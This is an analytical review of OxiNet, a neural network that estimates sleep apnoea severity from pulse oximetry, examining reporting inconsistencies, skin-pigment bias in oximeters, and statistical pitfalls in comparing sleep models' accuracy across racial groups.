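Before giving the oxygen signal to OxiNet, Levy and colleagues removed impossible values, such as those from a loose probe, and filled gaps of one or two readings by linear interpolation. OxiNet requires recordings of equal length, so they padded shorter nights to seven hours and cut longer ones to that length.

OxiNet has three branches. Two process the oxygen signal, one for short patterns and one for the whole night, and the third processes clinical details about the person. Oxygen is the only signal the network uses. The last layers combine the three branches and output an AHI.

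The training data were 90% of the usable recordings from the first SHHS visit, or about 5,060 nights, some of which served only for choosing the network's settings. OxiNet has about 870,000 adjustable parameters, far more than there were nights to learn from. To reduce overfitting, Levy and colleagues also trained it on altered copies of the recordings, for instance with random noise added. Training minimised the loss

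$$L = L_{\text{final}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{patterns}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{night}}$$

where each term is a mean squared difference between an estimated AHI and the reference. The last two terms come from temporary outputs attached to the two signal branches, which force each branch to become useful by itself. Their weights start at 1 and fall by a fifth every four rounds of training. After 100 rounds both are below 0.01, and almost only the final output counts.

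This loss doesn't match how doctors use the result. Estimating an AHI of 70 when the true value is 60 adds as much to the loss as estimating 24 when the true value is 14, but only the second error changes the diagnosis.

### Scores on six test sets

Levy and colleagues compared OxiNet with two simpler models trained on the same nights. One used the number of 3% oxygen dips per hour, and the other used 178 hand-designed features of the oxygen signal. Both also used age and sex.

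| Test set | Recordings | OxiNet, ICC | OxiNet, macro-F1 | 178 features, macro-F1 | Dip count, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHHS, first visit (held out) | About 560 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| SHHS, second visit | 605 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Valladolid | 357 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| CFS | 586 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| MrOS | 3,753 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| MESA | 2,002 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

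Small differences in the ICC are not worth interpreting, because the paper's reported values are inconsistent. The ICC for Valladolid is 0.95 in the text but 0.92 in the table, and the 0.94 for MrOS lies outside its own confidence interval of 0.95 to 0.99.

MESA has a high ICC but the lowest macro-F1. This can happen because the ICC mostly reflects whether a model separates very different AHIs, such as 5 and 60, while macro-F1 over severity classes depends heavily on how the model classifies people near the cut-offs.

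OxiNet and the two simpler models all lost 0.09 of macro-F1 between the SHHS internal test and MESA. A model that relies on a dip count, age and sex can memorise little that is specific to SHHS, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the shared loss. Either the oxygen signal is less closely related to the reference AHI in MESA, or more MESA participants have an AHI near a cut-off. In CFS, the simpler models lost 0.13 and 0.14 but OxiNet lost only 0.06, so the deep network does seem more robust to some changes.

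Levy and colleagues also found no difference between home and hospital recordings. They counted MrOS and MESA as hospital cohorts, although their methods section describes both as home studies. The conclusion still holds when this is corrected, since the home cohorts scored 0.80 and 0.75 and the hospital cohorts scored 0.77 and 0.78.

### What counts as a missed patient

According to the abstract, OxiNet missed 0.2% of patients with moderate or severe apnoea, compared with 21% for the best simpler model. The 0.2% is 11 people. But the confusion matrices, which count people by true and estimated class, include 15 people with severe apnoea whom OxiNet rated as having mild apnoea (13) or none (two).

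"Missed" therefore probably means an estimated AHI below 5. The 11 would then be the two severe and nine moderate cases that the model would have classified as healthy. "Missed" can't mean an estimate below 15, because the severe cases alone would exceed the total.

This definition leaves out everyone with moderate apnoea whom OxiNet rated as mild, which is defensible because a person told they have mild apnoea may still see a doctor. A macro-F1 of about 0.79 suggests that the model put roughly 1,600 of the 7,865 test recordings in the wrong class, nearly always a neighbouring one. There are six kinds of neighbouring error. If a sixth of the errors are moderate apnoea rated as mild, they affect about 270 people, or 6% of those with moderate or severe apnoea.

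The simpler model's 21% is hard to explain under the same definition. The model would have had to estimate fewer than 5 events per hour for about a fifth of the people who had at least 15, despite an ICC between 0.75 and 0.93. The figure more likely includes moderate cases rated as mild. If so, the two error rates in the abstract measure different kinds of error, and OxiNet's real advantage is less than a hundredfold.

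### Lung disease in Valladolid

The lung disease COPD had a much clearer effect than race. Only 20% of the Valladolid patients had COPD, but 58% of those whom OxiNet misclassified did. The risk of misclassification was therefore

$$\frac{0.58/0.20}{0.42/0.80} \approx 5.5$$

times as high with COPD as without it. If the model misclassified 23% of the cohort, which is roughly what a macro-F1 of 0.77 implies, the error rate was about 67% in patients with COPD and 12% in the others. An error rate of 12% would be lower than on SHHS itself, so lung disease could account for the whole drop in Valladolid. Some of that 12% may be due to an easy case mix, though, because many Valladolid patients have an AHI far above 30.

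A model that uses only the oxygen signal may mistake drops in oxygen caused by COPD for apnoea. Damaged lungs can also hide apnoea. Levy and colleagues mention two people in Valladolid with severe apnoea whom OxiNet misclassified, both of whom had severe COPD.

This comparison is more convincing than one between cohorts because the same hospital recorded both groups with the same protocol and technicians. Patients with COPD may still have differed from those without it in age, weight or AHI. The COPD gap is easier to manage than a racial gap, since a clinic usually knows who has COPD and can send those patients for a full PSG.

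### The racial gaps

The macro-F1 scores by race label were as follows:

| Cohort | Black | Hispanic | Chinese American | White | Whole cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFS | 0.66 | – | – | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| MESA | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Neither gap between Black and white participants is likely to be due to chance. If macro-F1 varied like accuracy, the 95% intervals for the gaps would be about 0.14 ± 0.07 in CFS and 0.07 ± 0.05 in MESA. The true intervals are wider because macro-F1 is noisier than accuracy and the members of CFS are related.

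The CFS row looks wrong at first. About 59% of the cohort is Black, so the average of 0.66 and 0.80, weighted by group size, is 0.72, well below the published 0.78. But macro-F1, unlike accuracy, is not an average over people. The score for a whole cohort can even be higher than the score of every group in it, as in this invented example:

| | No apnoea: correct / total | Apnoea: correct / total | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
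|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 85 / 90 | 5 / 10 | 90% | 0.72 |
| Group B | 5 / 10 | 85 / 90 | 90% | 0.72 |
| Both together | 90 / 100 | 90 / 100 | 90% | 0.90 |

In each group, the rare class has an F1 of only 0.5, which lowers the macro-F1. In the pooled data, neither class is rare.

The CFS figures can therefore all be right, but they give reason for caution about the gap of 0.14. They suggest that the two groups differ in severity, or that one of the four classes has very few people in one group. For example, if only 30 Black participants had severe apnoea, six more errors among them would lower the average recall over the four classes by five points. MESA is larger, and the weighted average of its four groups (0.745) agrees with the pooled score, so its gap of 0.07 is probably the better estimate.

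### How skin pigment can bias an oximeter

An oximeter's reading is an estimate. As the US FDA, the regulator of medical devices, explains, the reference measurement comes from blood drawn from an artery. The oximeter instead shines red and infrared light through the skin. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs more infrared light, and blood without it absorbs more red light. With each heartbeat, extra blood enters the small arteries, so the absorption pulses. The device divides the pulsing part of each signal (AC) by the steady part (DC) and compares the two colours:

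$$R = \frac{AC_{\text{red}}/DC_{\text{red}}}{AC_{\text{infrared}}/DC_{\text{infrared}}}$$

It then converts $R$ into an oxygen level using a curve the manufacturer fitted to blood samples from volunteers. A common textbook approximation is $110 - 25R$, so an $R$ of 0.6 gives 95%.

Dividing by the steady part would cancel out skin pigment, which doesn't pulse, if each lamp emitted a single wavelength. But ordinary light-emitting diodes emit a band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly. The red light that gets through dark skin therefore has a longer wavelength on average, which oxygen-poor blood absorbs less. This makes $R$ too low and the reading too high. White patients have melanin too, and *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (2026) calculated that oximeters unaffected by melanin would reduce the risk of undetected low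 oxygen by 83% in Black patients and 65% in white patients.

An oximeter that reads too high will miss sleep apnoea events only if its error grows as oxygen falls. A constant error, such as always reading 1.5 points too high, cancels out when one measures the size of a dip. The error does grow if pigment lowers $R$ by a fixed percentage. With $R$ 10% too low, a real dip from 95% to 91% appears as a dip from 96.5% to 92.9%. The measured dip is 3.6 points instead of 4, so the event no longer meets a 4% criterion.

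Early clinical studies of skin pigment and pulse oximeters gave mixed results, and many were too small to find an effect. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* lists one study with four dark-skinned patients and another with 15 Black patients. In the second study, one of the two devices was more accurate in Black patients than in others.

The question gained attention in 2020, when Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with arterial blood in hospital patients. According to *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, the true oxygen level was below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients who had a reassuring reading of 92% to 96%. *The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen saturation* later pooled 32 studies with 6,505 participants and found that oximeters read an average of 1.11 percentage points too high in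 people with dark skin (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 1.93) and 1.52 points too high in people described as Black (0.95 to 2.09).

These studies show that many oximeters read too high in dark skin. They provide less evidence about the dips of a few points within one sleeper that OxiNet depends on.

### Shallower dips in Black sleepers

Ali Azarbarzin of Harvard Medical School and colleagues looked for the effect in sleep recordings from 1,955 members of MESA, measuring the average oxygen drop after each breathing pause. The drop was smaller in Black than in white participants, even after they adjusted for age, sex, body mass index and smoking, according to the American Thoracic Society's description of the conference study, *The Severity of Sleep Apnea May Be Underestimated in Black Patients* (2023). The AHI was similar in the two groups, at 19.4 and 18.7 events per hour, MD Newsline reports.

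A sleep-clinic study, *Disparities in objective sleep measures among individuals who have undergone polysomnographic studies*, also found similar AHIs across groups. After adjustment, the average oxygen reading was 1.6 points higher in Black than in white patients. This difference is close to the 1.52-point error in the pooled hospital studies. Without blood samples, however, no one can tell how much of the difference was real.

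In November 2026, Azarbarzin and colleagues published a larger analysis of MESA and SHHS. They measured what proportion of breathing events, defined by airflow alone, came with an oxygen drop of at least 4%. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026), this proportion was 21% lower in Black than in white participants in MESA and 20% lower in SHHS. When they scored the events by heart-rate response instead, they found no comparable difference.

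The heart-rate result is evidence against the idea that Black participants simply had milder events. Another finding also points against it: among Black participants in both cohorts, severity measured by heart rate was associated with later cardiovascular events or death, while severity measured by oxygen was not significantly associated with them. This second finding is weaker evidence, because a significant association and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. Heart-rate responses may also reflect the health of the heart, not only the severity of apnoea.

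This doesn't prove that skin pigment is the cause, because the researchers compared race labels, not measured skin tone. Oxygen dips can also be shallower because breathing pauses are shorter, or because the lungs hold more oxygen when a pause begins. In 2023 Azarbarzin himself urged researchers to consider causes other than the oximeter.

### Rival explanations for OxiNet's gap

Levy and colleagues suggest two reasons for OxiNet's lower accuracy in Black and Hispanic participants: oximeter bias and the small number of such people in the training data. Small numbers can't explain the gap alone, because if the same oxygen signal went with the same AHI in every group, a network trained on white sleepers would be equally accurate for everyone. The training mix matters only if that relation differs between groups, because of the sensor or their physiology. Small numbers also don't explain the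 MESA results well, since Chinese American participants can't have been common in a mostly white training cohort, but their score was almost the same as that of white participants.

Skin pigment fits the results for the four MESA groups better, though not perfectly. Levy and colleagues say their results are consistent with published skin measurements for different ethnic groups. But people labelled Hispanic have a very wide range of skin tones, and OxiNet was nearly as inaccurate for them as for Black participants.

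A difference in AHI between groups could create a gap in scores even if OxiNet were unbiased. Suppose its errors have a standard deviation of 3 events per hour in everyone. A person with a true AHI of 14 then has a 37% chance of being misclassified as moderate, while a person with an AHI of 22 has only about a 1% chance of being misclassified. A group with more people near the cut-offs will therefore score lower. This is less likely in MESA, where Black and white participants have similar average AHIs, although the distributions could still differ. It remains a serious possibility in CFS.

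Age is a weaker explanation. OxiNet reached 0.80 both in the very old men of MrOS and in the white members of CFS, a much younger cohort than SHHS. Age could explain the gap in CFS only if its Black and white participants differed considerably in age and the model worked badly at one end of the age range.

Weight is harder to rule out because Levy and colleagues had no body mass index for MESA and so could not adjust for it, as Azarbarzin and colleagues did in their 2023 study of the same cohort. Heavier people tend to have deeper oxygen dips because their lungs hold less air when they lie down. If the Black participants were heavier on average, their weight should make OxiNet overestimate the AHI, whereas skin pigment should make it underestimate.

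Macro-F1 can't distinguish these two errors, because it treats overestimates and underestimates alike. A better test would be each group's average signed error (the estimated AHI minus the reference), ideally among people of similar weight and AHI. One small clue in the paper is that two people without apnoea, both Black members of MESA, received estimates in the moderate range. These overestimates are the opposite of what a simple pigment effect would produce, but two people are far too few to settle the question.

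Another test would be to retrain the network on many more Black sleepers and evaluate it in a new cohort. If the gap closed, the oxygen signal must still contain the necessary information. If the gap remained, the sensor or the labels would more likely be the problem.

### An error in both the input and the reference

A biased oximeter affects the reference AHI as well as OxiNet's input. Under the rule Levy and colleagues used, a hypopnoea counts if it comes with a 3% oxygen drop or an arousal. If the oximeter makes a real drop look smaller than 3% and the sleeper doesn't wake, the event is left out of the reference AHI. OxiNet receives the same oxygen signal and is likely to miss the event too, in which case the test counts their shared error as agreement.

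In a hypothetical example, a person sleeps for six hours and has 102 events that would count with a perfect oximeter. Skin pigment reduces the measured oxygen drop to less than 3% in 20 of these events, all hypopnoeas. Five of the 20 end in an arousal, so they stay in the reference, but the other 15 are lost. OxiNet's estimate leaves out all 20.

| | Events | AHI | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 102 | 17.0 | Moderate |
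| Reference | 87 | 14.5 | Mild |
| OxiNet | 82 | 13.7 | Mild |

The total error splits into a part that the test can measure and a part that it can't:

$$\underbrace{13.7-17.0}_{-3.3} = \underbrace{(13.7-14.5)}_{-0.8,\ \text{measured}} + \underbrace{(14.5-17.0)}_{-2.5,\ \text{hidden}}$$

The test detects a quarter of the error and scores the severity class as correct. If this is true of many Black participants, the real racial gap is larger than the published one.

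The shared error can also make OxiNet look less accurate than it is. The reference uses a sharp threshold, while OxiNet uses the whole shape of the signal and may still detect an event whose dip has shrunk from 3.2% to 2.8%. Levy and colleagues show an example in which the network gave weight to apnoeas that a rule-based dip detector had missed. In such cases, OxiNet's estimate could be close to the truth but above the reference, and the test would count the difference as an error. This might explain some of OxiNet's apparent overestimates in Black participants.

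The size of the hidden part depends on how hypopnoeas are defined. The shortfall of about 20% that Azarbarzin and colleagues found applies to a 4% criterion without arousals. It should be smaller for OxiNet's reference, because a hypopnoea with too little desaturation can still count if it comes with an arousal, and apnoeas count regardless of desaturation. A model trained and tested on AHIs under the 4% rule would be more affected. SHHS also supplied OxiNet's training labels, so the network may have learned from references that were already too low for Black participants.

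More data of the same kind won't solve this. *Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis of Obstructive Sleep Apnea Using Overnight Pulse Oximetry* (Yam, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of similar models. Pooling studies reduces random error, but if each study's reference depends on an oximeter with the same bias, the pooled result keeps that bias.

It would help to compare OxiNet's errors by race against a reference that doesn't use oxygen. Technicians in the NSRR cohorts first marked events by airflow alone, so researchers could use that count without rescoring the recordings. The count includes some trivial events, but there is no optical reason for it to depend on skin pigment.

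### What regulators ask of oximeters

Manufacturers have had little obligation to test oximeters for pigment bias. In 2013 the FDA recommended that they include people with diverse skin tones in their studies. According to an analysis described in Sleep Review, only 25% of the public summaries for oximeters the agency has cleared since 2016 contained any of 17 terms for race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the recommendation.

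The usual measure of accuracy also hides the problem. It is the root mean square error, $A_{rms}$, over all volunteers. Suppose that an oximeter's random errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and that it also reads 1.5 points too high in two dark-skinned volunteers out of ten. Then

$$A_{rms} = \sqrt{2.5^2 + 0.2 \times 1.5^2} \approx 2.6$$

which is barely above the 2.5 of an unbiased device. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, a study of devices that the English health service gave to Covid patients at home, found this measure insensitive to differences by skin tone that could matter clinically. It adds that the current international standard requires only ten participants.

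In January 2025 the FDA proposed stricter tests in its draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). The draft recommends at least 150 participants, with 20 to 24 pairs of oximeter and blood measurements from each. Testers would grade skin on the ten-shade Monk scale and measure its colour with an instrument. Manufacturers would have to show that the error varies little between skin tones. According to MedTech Dive, the draft excludes oximeters for "general wellness", which include many of those sold in pharmacies and online.

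The draft is not binding, and the agency had not finalised it by October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year, which means the agency will publish it if resources permit.

Better oximeters would not necessarily correct OxiNet's errors. If a new device recorded deeper dips in dark-skinned sleepers, the network would receive signals unlike its training data, and its estimates for those sleepers would change by an unknown amount. Researchers would have to test it again with the new device, because they could not measure the change using archived recordings from older oximeters.

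## Why studies of race and sleep models disagree

OxiNet was less accurate for Black participants than for white ones. Of three studies of sleep-staging models, however, one found no significant effect of race, one found a significant effect, and one called its model equitable. Their conclusions differ much more than their data do, mainly because the studies differ in how small a gap they could detect.

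### Three staging models

Attia and colleagues found no significant effect of ethnicity on the kappa of SleepPPG-Net2, the pulse-wave model, in four American cohorts after adjusting for age, sex, AHI and body mass index (BMI). They give no coefficient or confidence interval for ethnicity, so readers can't tell how large a gap the data rule out.

*SleepNetZero* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a model for a pad under the pillow that senses heartbeat, breathing and movement as small vibrations. The racial comparison used the same three signals extracted from PSG recordings, so its result doesn't cover the pad itself. Accuracy differed significantly between white, Black, Hispanic and other participants.

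He, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What radio waves tell us about sleep!*, used a bedside device that bounces weak radio waves off the sleeper. Software extracts breathing movements from the reflections, and a neural network identifies sleep stages from breathing alone. Of the 880 people with radio recordings, the 849 patients from Massachusetts General Hospital had race labels.

| Study | People compared | Measure | Adjusted for | Result for race |
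|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attia and colleagues | About 630 | Kappa, four stages | Age, sex, AHI, BMI | Not significant, size not given |
| Li and colleagues | 9,637 | Accuracy, five stages | Nothing | F = 6.24, p < 0.001 |
| He and colleagues | 849 | Accuracy and kappa, four stages | Nothing | Gaps of up to 2.1 points, not significant |

The figure of 630 is based on the assumption that Attia and colleagues analysed only the held-out tenth of MESA and the other three cohorts. If that tenth had the same racial mix as the whole of MESA, it included about 57 Black and 25 Chinese American participants. CFS would add about 150 Black participants.

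The radio-wave study gives the most detail:

| Race label | People | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 639 | 80.7% | 0.684 |
| Other | 111 | 80.1% | 0.683 |
| Black | 64 | 79.0% | 0.659 |
| Asian | 35 | 78.6% | 0.648 |

He et al. report p-values of 0.12 for the gap in accuracy between white and Black patients and 0.08 for the gap between white and Asian patients. Recalculating from the published averages and standard deviations gives the same value for the first gap but about 0.13 for the second. Neither gap is statistically significant by either calculation.

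### How large is the significant effect?

The F statistic compares the variation between group averages with the variation within groups. For a gap of a given size, it grows with the number of people, so a large F doesn't have to mean a large gap. With $k$ groups and $N$ people, the share of the variation in accuracy that race accounts for is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{(k-1)F}{(k-1)F + N - k}$$

With $F = 6.24$, $k = 4$ and $N = 9{,}637$, this is 0.0019, or about 0.2%. Li and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.10 between AHI and accuracy, so AHI accounts for 1% of the variance in accuracy, five times as much.

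Li and colleagues plot the groups' accuracies but don't print the averages, though the gap can be estimated roughly. If accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of about 8 points, as in the radio-wave study, and a single group making up 15% of the sample differs from everyone else, then 0.2% of the variance would correspond to a gap of about one point.

In the radio-wave study, He and colleagues called their model equitable, but they observed a 1.7-point gap between white and Black patients. That gap is larger than the one implied by the study that found a significant effect. With 64 Black patients, He and colleagues had only about a 15% chance of detecting a true gap of one point.

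The researchers also tested their model on larger cohorts, using breathing belts instead of radio waves. For each cohort, they report the average absolute gap in accuracy across all pairs of racial groups. In MESA this was 1.9 points, so at least one pair differs by at least that much. If accuracy varies as much in MESA as in their data overall, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.7 points even for the two smallest groups. The largest gap in MESA is therefore probably statistically significant, although they didn't test it.

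### Precision and equality

If a score varies between people with standard deviation $s$, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two groups extends on either side by about

$$1.96\, s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

A value of 0.14 for $s$ is realistic for kappa. He and colleagues found it for their patients, and so did Sridhar, Shoeb and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning for automated sleep staging using instantaneous heart rate*, on held-out SHHS nights. On recordings from an independent hospital dataset, Sridhar and colleagues found 0.17. With 0.14, the intervals are:

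| People in each group | 95% interval for the difference in kappa |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±0.08 |
| 100 | ±0.04 |
| 400 | ±0.02 |

Halving the interval takes four times as many people. Enlarging only the bigger group helps little, since the interval is still ±0.05 with 25 people in one group and 10,000 in the other.

A non-significant result means only that the confidence interval includes zero, and the interval may also include gaps that would matter to patients. To show that two groups are nearly equal, a researcher needs an equivalence test. This involves choosing a margin, the largest difference that would be unimportant in practice, and then testing whether the data rule out a larger gap in either direction. At the usual 5% level, this means checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin.

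He and colleagues did not run such a test, but their published figures are enough for an approximate one. With a margin of 0.05 in kappa, chosen here only as an example, the results are:

| Comparison | Difference in kappa | 90% interval | Within ±0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 0.002 | −0.014 to 0.018 | Yes |
| White minus other | 0.001 | −0.022 to 0.024 | Yes |
| White minus Black | 0.025 | −0.006 to 0.056 | No |
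| White minus Asian | 0.036 | −0.003 to 0.075 | No |

None of the four differences is significant, but only the first two comparisons are evidence of near-equality. The data on Black and Asian patients are compatible with either no gap or a gap larger than the margin. It is therefore fair to call the result "equitable" for sex, but the word is too strong for race.

A difference can also be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test. With thousands of people, a gap of one point might have a 90% confidence interval of 0.6 to 1.4 points, which excludes zero but lies well within a margin of two points. The researcher must choose the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to choose one that the model passes. Ideally, the margin is based on the size of error that would change a patient's treatment.

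### Which explanations fit

The effect of skin pigment on optical sensors can't explain the pattern among the staging studies. If it did, there would be a gap for SleepPPG-Net2, which uses light, and none for the other two models, which use no optical signal. But the only significant result came from one of the non-optical models. Attia and colleagues contrast their finding with evidence that ethnicity affects oximeter readings.

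One possible reason for the disagreement is that the pulse-based model does not use oxygen levels. Its preprocessing also rescales each pulse recording to a standard size, which would cancel out a uniformly weaker signal from darker skin, but not any added noise. However, the study of this model could have missed a gap in kappa of about 0.03 between Black and white participants, so a small effect of pigment remains possible.

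The difference in task better explains why OxiNet's gap was so much larger. OxiNet estimates the AHI from the depth and shape of oxygen dips, which a biased oximeter distorts. A sleep-staging model can rely on the timing of heartbeats and breaths, and technicians assign its reference labels mainly from the EEG, which skin pigment doesn't affect. The sizes of the gaps aren't directly comparable, because a 0.07 loss in macro-F1 over severity classes isn't equivalent to a 0.07 loss in kappa over sleep stages. The radio-wave model also estimates the AHI, but without oxygen readings. Comparing its AHI estimates across racial groups would help separate the effect of the task from that of the sensor, but the study's demographic tables cover only sleep staging.

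Attia and colleagues suggest that their model was equally accurate across groups because its training data, mainly from MESA, were racially mixed. This is plausible, but Li and colleagues also trained on MESA and found a difference between groups. The proportion may matter, since MESA supplied about a fifth of the participants in Li's study but roughly four fifths of the people used to train Attia's final model. Testing this would require training the same network on racially mixed and unmixed data of equal size.

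He and colleagues tried a more direct method. After training the whole network, they retrained its last three layers with each Black participant counted eight times as heavily as anyone else. They report that this made performance more even, although gaps remained. The paper's text lists MESA as training data, but a table marks it as external.

The choice of metric can also create a gap between groups. Li and colleagues' model correctly labels 84% of N2 epochs but only 53% of N3 epochs. If one group has 15 more minutes of N3 and 15 fewer of N2 in an eight-hour recording, the model's accuracy for that group will be about one percentage point lower, even if it recognises each stage equally well in both groups. This difference is as large as the gap implied by the F statistic.

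Averages can hide failures too. Sridhar and colleagues found that the median accuracy of their heart-rate model was only slightly lower in the oldest people, but that many more of their nights had an accuracy below 60%. Some of the networks that Hossain and Kshirsagar fine-tuned had a good kappa but recognized deep sleep poorly. Neither study compared racial groups, but a study that compared them only by average kappa could miss similar problems.

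Li and colleagues pooled six cohorts with very different racial mixes, so their comparison of Black and white participants is partly a comparison of studies, which is a serious problem for their result. They also found higher accuracy in men, whereas Attia and colleagues found lower kappa in men. Differences between cohorts may explain Li and colleagues' finding too, since about half the men in their pooled data came from the all-male MrOS cohort.

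### Adjusting for apnoea and weight

Attia and colleagues adjusted for AHI and BMI, while the other two studies did not, which could account for some of the disagreement. In Li and colleagues' data, accuracy is about 0.8 points lower for each standard deviation increase in AHI and 0.6 points lower for each standard deviation increase in BMI. If one racial group averaged half a standard deviation higher on both, its accuracy would be up to 0.7 points lower, which is most of a one-point gap. The actual difference would be smaller because AHI and BMI are correlated.

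Whether a researcher should adjust for a factor such as apnoea severity depends on the research question. Suppose severe apnoea is more common in group B than in group A, and the model is less accurate in severe apnoea regardless of race. Adjusting for severity then removes the whole accuracy gap between the groups, but members of group B still receive less accurate results on average.

The case for adjusting is that it points to a remedy. In this example, more training data from people with severe apnoea might help both groups, while a better sensor for dark skin would not help.

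The argument against adjusting for illness and weight is that they may be part of how racial inequality affects patients. If group B has more severe apnoea because its members wait longer for a referral, adjustment removes a consequence of unequal care from the comparison. A hospital deciding whether the model is good enough for group B needs the unadjusted figure, because it can't treat its patients as if they had a different AHI. Researchers need the adjusted figure to look for the cause of a difference between groups, so a study should report both. For OxiNet, this should now be feasible in MESA, since Attia and colleagues had BMI for that cohort.

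Adjustment can also reveal a racial gap. In the radio-wave study, average kappa was 0.709 in patients under 40 and 0.655 in those aged 60 or over, but He et al. did not adjust their racial comparison for age. If the Black patients were younger than the white patients, their age would have raised their average kappa and hidden part of any gap.

Adjusting for AHI can also mislead if oximeters read too high in dark skin, because the recorded AHI may be too low for some Black participants. A researcher who matches people on recorded AHI will then compare these participants with white participants whose apnoea is milder, and some of the effect of apnoea will look like an effect of race.

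Attia and colleagues also tested interactions between their variables. In a model with interactions, the coefficient for ethnicity may describe the accuracy gap only at one value of the other variables, such as an average AHI. That coefficient can be close to zero even if the sleep model is much less accurate for Black people with severe apnoea, so the interaction has to be examined too.

### Many groups and their intersections

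Comparing four racial groups in pairs takes six tests. If all four groups were equal and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be $1 - 0.95^6$, or 26%. The real chance is somewhat lower because the pairs share groups. Dividing people by four racial groups, two sexes and three age bands gives 24 groups, and 24 independent tests would produce at least one false positive 71% of the time.

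Thapa and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, when they tested whether SleepFM-2 could predict 939 diseases. It suits that purpose because the main danger is a false discovery. But the correction also makes real differences easier to miss, which may be worse than a false alarm when checking whether a model is equally accurate across groups. A reasonable compromise is to name a few important comparisons in advance, correct for those, and publish estimates with intervals for the rest.

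Checking a model's performance by race and by sex separately can miss differences between groups defined by both. Suppose a model has a kappa of 0.60 for Black women and white men, and 0.70 for Black men and white women. If the four groups are equally large, the average kappa is 0.65 for each race and for each sex, so neither check shows a difference.

Small numbers make it hard to study combinations of race, age and sex. If the 64 Black patients in the radio-wave study had the same mix of age and sex as the other patients, about 12 were women aged 60 or over. The 95% interval for their average kappa alone would be about ±0.08. MESA is much more useful because it includes roughly 310 Black women, most of them probably over 60. If a researcher could test the model on all of them and on MESA's 400 or so white women, the interval for the difference in average kappa would be about ±0.02.

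### What recent foundation models check

Shuai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OSF*, pretrained a sleep foundation model and compared it with the first version of SleepFM. They divided CFS by age and MESA by sex, then fine-tuned and tested a separate classifier within each group. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, in per cent:

| Task and model | CFS, younger | CFS, older | MESA, men | MESA, women |
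|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep staging, SleepFM | 97.9 | 96.8 | 94.6 | 94.2 |
| Sleep staging, OSF | 98.1 | 97.6 | 95.5 | 96.1 |
| Hypopnoea detection, SleepFM | 92.2 | 83.6 | 74.5 | 76.8 |
| Hypopnoea detection, OSF | 91.0 | 85.3 | 77.4 | 77.9 |

Shuai and colleagues conclude that OSF is fairer than SleepFM because its scores vary less between groups in most cases. They measure disparity as the standard deviation of the two groups' scores, which is about 30% smaller than the gap between them. For hypopnoeas in CFS, they report a disparity of 4.03 for OSF, but the actual gap between younger and older people is 5.7 points, compared with 8.6 for SleepFM. More than a third of the reduction in the gap came from a lower score in younger people. For sleep staging in MESA, OSF slightly widened the gap between the sexes but improved the scores for both.

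The CFS results are also very uncertain, because the test set has only 26 recordings for both age groups together.

Training a separate classifier for each group tests something different from the three staging studies. It shows whether the pretrained encoder extracts enough information to stage sleep in that group, but not whether one finished model works for everyone. If a pattern in the encoder's output usually means REM sleep in younger people and light sleep in older people, two separate classifiers can each learn the right meaning, but a shared one must be wrong for one of the groups. If one group has too few recordings to learn from, separate training can also create a gap between groups that a shared classifier wouldn't have. To reproduce the published scores, a clinic would have to choose a classifier based on each patient's age or sex.

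This analysis leaves out race, although MESA has race labels. Dei Rossi and colleagues' analysis of the Bern registry also leaves it out. *Hypnos* (2026), which presents another foundation model, calls for more work on performance across demographic groups.

Comparing OSF's performance across racial groups would need no new recordings. Shuai and colleagues kept all 1,721 of their MESA recordings out of pretraining, but the test set has only 180, perhaps 22 of them from Chinese American participants. With cross-validation, they could train one shared classifier on part of MESA and test it on the rest, then repeat this with different parts until every participant had a score. If the recordings have the same racial mix as the whole cohort, the interval for the difference in kappa between Black and white participants would then be about ±0.02.

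## What can be inferred when race was not recorded

Some test cohorts have no race labels. Attia and colleagues could compare ethnic groups only in their four American cohorts, because they had no ethnicity data for CAP, from Italy, or SLEEPAI, from Tel Aviv. Dei Rossi and colleagues left race out of their analysis of the Bern registry.

Even when a test did not record patients' race, its results bound how badly the model could be performing for a racial group, but the bound is often too loose to be useful. A tighter bound requires new data or an assumption about who belongs to the group.

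### Why labels go missing

Attia and colleagues don't explain the gap in their data, but European law is a plausible reason for some of the missing labels. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats racial or ethnic origin as sensitive data, which organisations may process only on specific grounds such as explicit consent or scientific research. A 1995 directive already set similar limits when CAP was published in 2001, and Swiss law also classes such data as sensitive. None of these laws forbids a sleep clinic from asking volunteers about their ethnicity for a study, so custom probably matters too. Official statistics in Italy and Switzerland record citizenship and place of birth, not race, and a hospital that has never recorded race can't provide it to researchers.

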